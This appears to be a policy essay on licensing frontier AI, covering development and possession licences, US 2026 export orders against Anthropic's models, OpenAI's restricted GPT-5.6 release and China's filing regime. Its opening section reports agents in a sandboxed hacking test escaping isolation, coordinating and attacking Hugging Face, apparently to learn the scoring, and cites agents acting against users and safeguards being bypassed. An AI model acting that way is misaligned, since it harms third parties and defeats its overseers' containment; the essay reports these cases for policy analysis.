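While a developer waits for permission to release a model, its engineers can already use it to write code, run experiments and build the next model. A licence that applies only on release does not prevent this. After release, customers decide what the model does from day to day, and the regulator can usually reach them only through the developer.

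### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

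A research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so OpenAI would never have applied for a deployment licence for it. The company shut the model down after the attack. OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the guardrails on its commercial services would have recognised the attack as unsafe. A company could therefore meet every licence condition about protecting the public from its products and still have an accident like this one.

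Licensing would probably lead to more tests of this kind, because before a regulator allows a release, it needs to know whether the model can hack. The law would have to cover how developers contain those tests as well as what the tests find.

OpenAI had some warning. The Next Web reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models being tested were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff let the evaluation continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

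The law did little to bring such warnings to officials' attention. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, complained that reporting was still voluntary. In the European Union, the duty to report serious incidents begins once a company places a model on the market, so it may not have covered the research model. It might still have applied to the incident if GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that took part, was on the market there. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments, but it gives the state no power to halt that use.

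METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. Its researchers spent six days at the company, covered about one week of events, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that, in drafting the report, it took account of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

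Other developers have had similar, mostly smaller problems. In May 2026 METR published a study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Rules that start earlier

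The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues considered would cover models at this stage. It could require good security, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. It would also let regulators see new abilities early enough to update the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations to limit the burden on newcomers.

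A register would have recorded the escape in late May. Someone would still have had to read the entry and stop the tests, so the regulator would need the right to see the register and the power to act on it.

*Certified Safe* treats internal use as a form of deployment that needs its own approval. A model that only trusted employees could use might face fewer tests for bias than a public chatbot, but using it without any approval would be illegal. Unapproved internal use would be hard to detect, for example if a company finished a supervised training run and then secretly copied the model for its engineers. According to the paper, the temptation to do this would probably be greatest when very valuable AI seems close.

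The regulator would at least know that the model existed, since a large training run is hard to hide and a company would struggle to keep a secret shared by hundreds of engineers. But the most valuable use of the model might be helping a small team choose research ideas, which would be much harder to notice.

### A reason to keep the best model in-house

If selling a model requires a licence and using it internally does not, the licence makes internal use relatively more attractive. Suppose a chip earns a developer $3 an hour in profit when it serves customers, and $2.80 an hour in expected future profit when it does research. The developer would rather serve customers, but if the licence's tests and delays reduce that profit by 50 cents an hour, to $2.50, research becomes the better use of the chip.

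Developers both use their models themselves and sell access to them, so a licence would shift them toward internal use without ending sales. A developer could go on selling an older model while its own staff used the new one. Officials and the public would then know less about what the best models can do, and the developer would have the new model to itself for longer.

Developers need revenue to pay for their computing, and Anthropic would struggle to meet its commitments of at least $518 billion without customers. But investors will sometimes fund a company that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Such a company has no deployment licence to lose, so the threat of revocation can't restrain it.

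The power to halt releases proposed in Just Security alongside training licences has this gap, because it applies only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. This limit is meant to keep regulators from interfering with training and testing. A developer that kept its model for itself and a few partners would not trigger the power.

### Licences to possess and use

Governments already license some dangerous materials whether or not the holder sells them. American companies and universities need a licence to possess or use plutonium or enriched uranium. They have to keep records of their stock, check it regularly and report losses. The rules are looser where the danger is small. A manufacturer needs a licence to put radioactive americium in smoke detectors, but a household doesn't need one to own a smoke detector.

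The rules for controlled drugs work in a similar way. The Drug Enforcement Administration registers laboratories as well as distributors, and a scientist who wants to study heroin must submit a research plan. Patients don't have to register, but they may possess a controlled medicine only with a valid prescription. The Federal Select Agent Program likewise covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, even if they never transfer a sample.

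A possession licence for AI would apply from the moment a training run produced a sufficiently capable model. It would cover the developer, a cloud company storing the weights and anyone who bought a copy. It would also make revocation a stronger threat. In the earlier example of a race for a $1 trillion prize, revoking a deployment licence could not deter a developer that could keep the prize through internal use. Revoking a possession licence would prohibit that use too.

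Weights are harder to account for than uranium, though. A stock check should reveal a stolen kilogram of uranium, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Regulators would have to rely on records of who had access to the weights and how much data left the building. A company that lost its licence would have to delete the model, and an inspector could not easily prove that no copy remained. The government would also need to exempt ordinary open-weight models, as it does the radioactive material in smoke detectors, or millions of people would be breaking the law.

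### Limits on using AI to build AI

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposed a narrower restriction on internal use. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give outside evaluators time to examine the model first.

A 90-day wait would have the most effect when development was fastest and evaluators had the least time. If a developer takes six months to build each model, the wait could lengthen that to nine months at most, and probably less, because engineers could keep working with older models. If AI cut the development time to two months, the same wait could extend it to five.

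Much would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". A developer could try to avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into several small ones. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research organisation led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed several stricter options in *How to pace the US frontier*, though it calls them tentative. Kokotajlo complained in The Indian Express that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents.

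The simplest option is a temporary pause on making models more capable, including internal ones. A less drastic one would make developers use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This would also reverse the incentive in the chip example, because a developer could not move most of its chips to internal research however profitable that became. Auditors would need to check that the customers were real, because a developer could otherwise pay another company to generate training data and count the work as a sale. The proposal would therefore also ban developers from buying such data.

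Another option would bar developers from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. The AI Futures Project expects that developers would then usually release a model before using it for their own research. They would have less reason to keep their best models private, and the public would see new abilities before those abilities sped up AI development.

But open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three to seven months. Under a nine-month rule, American developers would probably have to do their research with models weaker than those anyone could download. A Chinese developer could also use a new American model for research before the company that built it could. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, since there would be less to distil or steal. That is plausible for developers that depend heavily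 on American models, but less plausible for those that can make their own advances.

The AI Futures Project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might set a limit of 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance would reach about 40% in 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this level of risk is enormously high by aviation standards, but its example assumes a 75% risk if development continues at full speed. Assessors have no reliable way to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so companies would put a lot of effort into disputing the estimates.

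None of these rules would necessarily have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was testing its research model, and the tests did not involve using it to build another model.

| Rule | When it applies | Would it cover a model that the developer only tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence | On release to others | No |
| Development licence | Before or during training | Yes |
| Possession licence | As long as someone holds the weights | Yes |
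| Amodei's waiting period | Before a much stronger model helps build the next | Probably not |
| Nine-month rule | When a developer uses a model for AI research | Not if the law exempts testing, as AI Futures Project would prefer |
| Minimum share of computing for customers | All the time | Only by limiting the computing available for tests |

### Checking customers

A deployment licence can require the developer to check who its customers are, but a person's identity is weak evidence of what they intend to do. Suppose a developer has a million customers, of whom 100 plan a serious attack, and its checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly reject 1% of everyone else. The developer would stop 90 attackers, miss 10, and turn away about 10,000 honest customers, or about 111 for each attacker stopped.

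These numbers are a reason to check only the customers who want dangerous abilities. A developer could give everyone the ordinary model and reserve unrestricted help with hacking for an approved list of security professionals. OpenAI has a "trusted access" programme of this kind. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to it after the July attack, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Such access would have been useful to Hugging Face earlier, when commercial models refused to help it investigate.

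Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers the case strong evidence that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. A developer will naturally approve large, well-known companies first, but many of the organisations that need help are small. A licence could require the developer to publish its approval criteria, answer applications within a few days and provide a faster route for victims of an attack.

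#### A driver's licence for AI

Governments could also license users directly. Supporters of an "AI driver's licence" would require people to take a course and pass an exam before using an advanced model. They suggest an online course of five to twelve hours and no background check, to keep the licence cheap and quick to get. Companies would have to confirm that each user had a licence.

An exam might reduce careless mistakes, such as giving an agent access to a bank account without setting a spending limit. It would do little about malicious users, who can pass exams too. If a billion users had to take an eight-hour course, they would spend eight billion hours on it, about as much as four million people work in a year. Police can stop a driver on the road, but they have no similar way to check someone running a downloaded model at home.

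A licence for particular abilities makes more sense. A biologist or security tester could apply once to a public authority, which would check their background and employer. They could then use the licence with any developer. This would help small biology laboratories that a cautious developer might turn away, because the developer would no longer have to pay for the checks. The law could also protect a developer that relied on the authority's decision in good faith.

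Officials would find it much easier to revoke a user's licence than a developer's, since hardly anyone else would suffer. Suppose the licence lets a security tester earn an extra $50,000 a year, which makes it worth $500,000 at a 10% discount rate. If abuse has a 50% chance of being detected and detected abuse has an 80% chance of leading to revocation, the threat of losing the licence would deter abuses worth up to $200,000 to the tester. A criminal gang might offer more, so the authority would still need prosecutors. User licences also wouldn't help with accidents like the one in July, when no user had asked the agents to attack anyone.

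### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a far tighter restriction on its customers than any law required. Anthropic had no deployment licence to lose, so fear of revocation can't explain the decision.

Its stated purpose was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The $100 million committed to helping them is consistent with that purpose, but a developer that cared only about profit might have done the same. Suppose a company worth $500 billion believed that a public release had a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy a tenth of its value. The expected loss would be $2.5 billion, the same as the cost of a three-month delay in the earlier example.

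Restricting access to Mythos had other advantages for Anthropic. The company had complained two months earlier about distillation by Chinese developers, and the restriction made the model harder to distil. It also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and closer relationships with important customers. Anthropic could still sell its other models, so it gave up only the extra revenue Mythos would have earned. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if restraint threatened its whole business.

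Just Security also mentions reports that unauthorised users got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models within weeks of the announcement. A licence could have required Anthropic to report such a breach and fix its cause, but could not have guaranteed that none would occur.

Competitors soon made the restriction less effective. On a hacking test published on 11 May, Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120, according to figures quoted by Willison. Restricting a model achieves little once a rival sells an equivalent one, as Anthropic argued when it objected to the Commerce Department's order in June. A licence could have applied the same limits to both companies' models.

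## Who decides: government control of model releases in the United States and China

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no federal law required either company to hold a licence. China has required companies to file public generative AI services with a regulator since 2023. Developers in both countries now have to consider what officials want before launching a model, but China publishes most of its rules.

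### From a voluntary review to an export order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was milder than earlier drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review compulsory. A later draft would have given officials up to 90 days with each model. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May after pressure from the industry, and the order Trump signed cut the period to 30 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called this "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release.

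The order directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to devise a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and officials would choose those partners together.

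The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing gave developers little protection. The published text preserves all of the agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still require a licence under export law. It also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so developers could not have sued to hold the government to the disclaimer.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires a single company to get a licence for exports that others may make freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated any foreigner's use of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 as an export, even if the foreigner worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models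 off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared the models would help military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could have said whom he feared the models would help without explaining how.

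The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

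OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model's three versions to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was doing this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Commerce Department staff ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The government then gave OpenAI a "green light", according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

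### A framework that companies had to remember

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. When journalists asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

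Officials presented the final version to a group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

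*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports further details from sources briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either of the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework restricts internal use for a month, which an ordinary deployment licence would not do.

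The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a strange exemption for a security review, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. It also gives a developer that dislikes the review a reason to publish its weights. But according to Nolan, some argue that the exclusion could hurt open developers, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved.

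On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears about problems. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use.

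The companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees should also hold their first compliance reviews by 31 January. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

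### Was this licensing?

In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps had created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It reasoned that the president now set the standards for powerful models, chose their first users and decided when the public could have them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank that rarely agrees with the Center, also called the arrangement "de facto licensing".

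The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release a model. The official added that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary.

| Step | Did the company have to wait? | Were the criteria public? | What could happen if it refused? |
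|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No | No, the test is classified | Nothing under the order itself |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Yes, before serving any foreigner | No | Fines or prison under export law |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Officially no | No | Perhaps a letter like Anthropic's |
| Framework, August | Officially no | No | Unclear |
| Accord, 29 September | No | Yes, but with no standards for audits | No penalty |

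The Center for American Progress is right about June and early July. Anthropic needed an actual licence, though for export, not release, and OpenAI waited for officials to approve its customers. The government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so it matters less whether the law required OpenAI to wait.

The comparison with licensing no longer holds after a release. OpenAI did not receive a license in July that listed its duties and that the government could revoke for violations. The government gained the power to refuse a release, as a licensing authority can, but not the continuing control over a company's conduct that supporters of licensing want. The think tank also made its argument before the accord, under which companies supervise themselves. The Commerce Department still has the power it used in June, though, and the accord does not limit that power.

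### The case for intervening

The administration had a serious reason to act. The original Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Mayer Brown, an American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's new models. If the warning was accurate, every day of delay gave foreign intelligence services time to use the method. Congress had not given anyone the power to suspend a dangerous model, so officials used a law they could apply the same evening.

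Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the order's withdrawal to his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. On this account, the government stopped the models, examined them with Anthropic's help and let them return once the risk had fallen. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

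Another reason officials delayed GPT-5.6 was that they believed a staggered launch would let American intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments had the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also saw "a lot of sense" in giving critical infrastructure operators time to repair their systems first.

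Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said the method it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published anything that would let outsiders judge. The quick reversal doesn't show who was right either, because officials would have withdrawn the order whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or they had discovered their own mistake.

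The order was also much broader than the stated fear. To keep two models from Chinese and Russian spies, it barred British and Canadian customers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers from using them. A narrower order would have been difficult to enforce, since a spy can pose as a Canadian, but Anthropic could comply with the department's order only by cutting off everyone's access.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe two moves by foreign developers that they see as responses to the order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so it can have changed only its timing and its sales pitch, but the order had made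 that pitch much more persuasive to foreign customers.

### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI's preview began exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI "took note" of what had happened to its competitor. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed its launch because of the threat.

OpenAI and the government were already talking before the threat. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month, and that Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company already thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to require its approval for each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 customers.

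OpenAI also gave safety reasons, writing that it had combined stronger safeguards with a phased release because tests could not capture every way of misusing the model. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. If so, OpenAI's support for a phased release may have grown after the government asked for one.

The company also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Officials were still writing the framework, and a cooperative company could expect to influence it. Waiting also carried less commercial risk than usual, because Anthropic's best models were unavailable to most customers until July.

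Waiting could have been worthwhile for OpenAI even if it thought an order like the one Anthropic received was unlikely. Suppose that a public launch would have earned OpenAI an extra $10 million a day in profit. Waiting 13 days then cost it $130 million. If OpenAI had launched anyway and the government had then shut the model down for 18 days, it would have lost $180 million in profit and perhaps another $1 billion from customers who no longer trusted the service. On these invented figures, waiting was the better choice if OpenAI thought the chance of a shutdown was above 11%.

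Most plausibly, OpenAI would have staggered the launch somewhat anyway, and Anthropic's experience made OpenAI accept much tighter limits than it wanted. OpenAI acted before there was a rule, like the British bookmakers who changed their VIP schemes when the Gambling Commission asked. This is weak evidence for licence-based restraint, because OpenAI accepted a limit that officials had chosen rather than deciding for itself that a wide release was too risky.

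### What a company protects when the rules are secret

A company that knows the conditions of its licence can protect the licence by meeting them. If the conditions are secret, the company has to guess what they are, and it also has to protect the officials' opinion of it.

Suppose the government delays one release in five by three months, and each delay costs the company $2.5 billion, as in the earlier example. Under published safety standards, spending another $100 million on safeguards might cut the chance of a delay from 20% to 5%. That saves the company an average of $375 million, so it spends the money. Under secret standards, the company can't tell which safeguards count. The same spending might cut the chance only to 17% and save $75 million, less than the safeguards cost. If spending $10 million on lobbying and helpful gestures would cut the chance to 10%, saving $250 million, the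 company will do that instead.

The largest developers have some idea of what the government is looking for. OpenAI's engineers spent days with the government's testers and presumably learned what worried them. Smaller developers had no such chance. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company outside the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a review it knew little about. In September, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing it only with the biggest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

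The government has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government considered most useful. The coalition accepts that officials may withhold parts of the framework for security. Officials could still publish the kinds of danger they test for, the procedure, the deadlines and the reasons for each decision.

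#### Favours and punishments

Secret criteria also make it hard to detect when officials apply them for political reasons. Before the June order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but without published criteria, Anthropic can't prove any influence and the department can't easily disprove it.

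Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government's role in choosing early users could lead to the "weaponization" of access against companies in conflict with the administration. Jain also warned, in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, that officials could use security as a pretext for blocking a model they disliked on ideological grounds.

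The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical cases. An administration could make its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other party's. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center also fears that officials could privately demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. A company that agreed would have little reason to reveal it.

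No such abuse is publicly known, and the think tank is a partisan critic of this president. But every later administration could inherit the same power. A formal licensing law would not remove the danger, because officials can apply a published standard unfairly too, but a rejected company could compare its treatment with that standard.

### Safeguards and the courts

Most proposed safeguards would write the government's power into a statute and limit it. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, provided that officials disclose them, courts can review them and Congress can overturn them. Its limits would apply whichever law officials used, so officials could not avoid them by turning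 to export controls. The bills in Congress that would let officials halt a model contain some of the same protections.

Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that needs no new statute. The Commerce Department could publish a technical description of the models it is concerned about, using the export rules' category for newly controlled technology. Every developer would then know in advance whether it needed a licence.

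#### Prior restraint

American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights. They advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection anyway. A licensing scheme for speech can survive if it has four features:

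- Officials apply clear standards.
- They decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

The June letter would do badly on this test. It set no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance, and it put the burden on the company to obtain a licence. The department acted fairly quickly, but no deadline required it to. The August framework at least has a 30-day limit.

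Much would also depend on what a regulator tested. Mark and Scher think courts would readily accept a rule about a model's conduct, such as whether it tries to escape its developer's control. A rule about the subjects a model may discuss has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on instructions for biological weapons might meet that standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Courts would almost certainly strike down a secret demand for more flattering political answers, but only if someone learned of it and sued.

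AI research would be harder to classify. To block its publication, the government must show that publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge found that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb met this standard and blocked it, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

#### Powers that Congress has not granted

An agency can use only the powers Congress has given it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great political or economic significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which surveys the laws a president might use, reaches the same practical conclusion, that existing powers could support parts of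 a licensing system but a complete one needs an act of Congress.

Export law gives the Commerce Department broad authority over technology that leaves the country, so the June letter had a stronger legal basis than a general licensing order would have. But Mayer Brown identifies three new steps in the letter. The department treated a whole model as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights. It counted remote use as an export, although its published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that remote use was not one. And it applied a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreigner.

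The law also has a gap for openly released models, where control would matter most. LawAI notes that export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download. The letter could stop Anthropic from serving a Canadian user over the internet, but a similar letter might not have stopped it from publishing the weights for everyone.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the letter on 30 June, and the government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. An agency that withdraws an unusual order within weeks can avoid a ruling on whether the order was legal, and it remains free to issue another.

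A new licensing agency would face the opposite problem of being too slow. According to Mark and Scher, an important federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 in public comment and 90 in a second review. That adds up to seven or eight months, or a year if the agency allows the 180 days of comment that complex rules sometimes need, not counting the time to write the rule. Developers would have released several models by then. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but they also give smaller companies a say.

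#### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes their property. Courts have often treated a licence someone already holds as property for this purpose, but an applicant has a weaker claim. Mark and Scher think due process is a small obstacle to licensing AI, as long as the law states clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

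A formal licence would therefore protect a developer from the government better than the 2026 arrangement does. Except in an emergency, a licence holder could demand to hear the evidence and answer it before losing its licence, a right that OpenAI's green light did not give the company. This right also slows revocation, as the opioid distributors' cases showed, so lawmakers would have to decide how much delay to accept in return for fairness.

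### China's filing system

China's requirement depends on who will use a service. Under the 2023 measures, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this to include almost any public chatbot. The measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. So Chinese developers, like American ones, can use their newest models internally without permission.

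More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, compared with 302 services in the CAC's count a year earlier. Products must display their filing numbers, and the CAC can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. An app that only connects to a model already on file goes through an easier local registration. The system is therefore much closer to a deployment licence than anything in the United States, even though it is called a filing.

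A technical standard from February 2024 describes what the regulator wants. It lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on another list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. This second limit prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

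The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass but not of those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Companies can also revise a model after an official objects and resubmit it, which would leave no public record of a refusal.

Publishing weights appears to fall outside the system, because the measures regulate services. A Chinese developer can put a model on an international website for anyone to download, but must file before running a public chatbot on the same model in China. The 2024 standard puts some indirect pressure on developers of open models to file, because it directed companies that build public services on someone else's model to choose one already on file. A developer that doesn't file loses that business in China.

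Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. China's position near the frontier supports this conclusion, but its review mostly covers what chatbots tell the public and largely excludes internal research and downloadable weights. A licence that required testing each model's ability to hack or help build weapons, and that also covered weights, could cause much longer delays.

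American critics fear that officials will secretly use safety reviews to control political speech, which is an open purpose of China's review. Chinese developers restrain their products to avoid losing a valuable permission, so licence-based restraint probably works there. But they learn to avoid answers that officials dislike, and a model that passes the review could still be good at breaking into a bank's computer systems.

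### India's two-week requirement

India briefly required permission too. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit approval before offering Indian users AI models that were "under-tested" or unreliable. A week earlier, a minister had said that an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi broke Indian law.

The ministry didn't define an under-tested model or explain how to apply for permission. Start-ups and investors protested, and within days the minister said the requirement was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. Lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create such a duty. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the need for permission and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.
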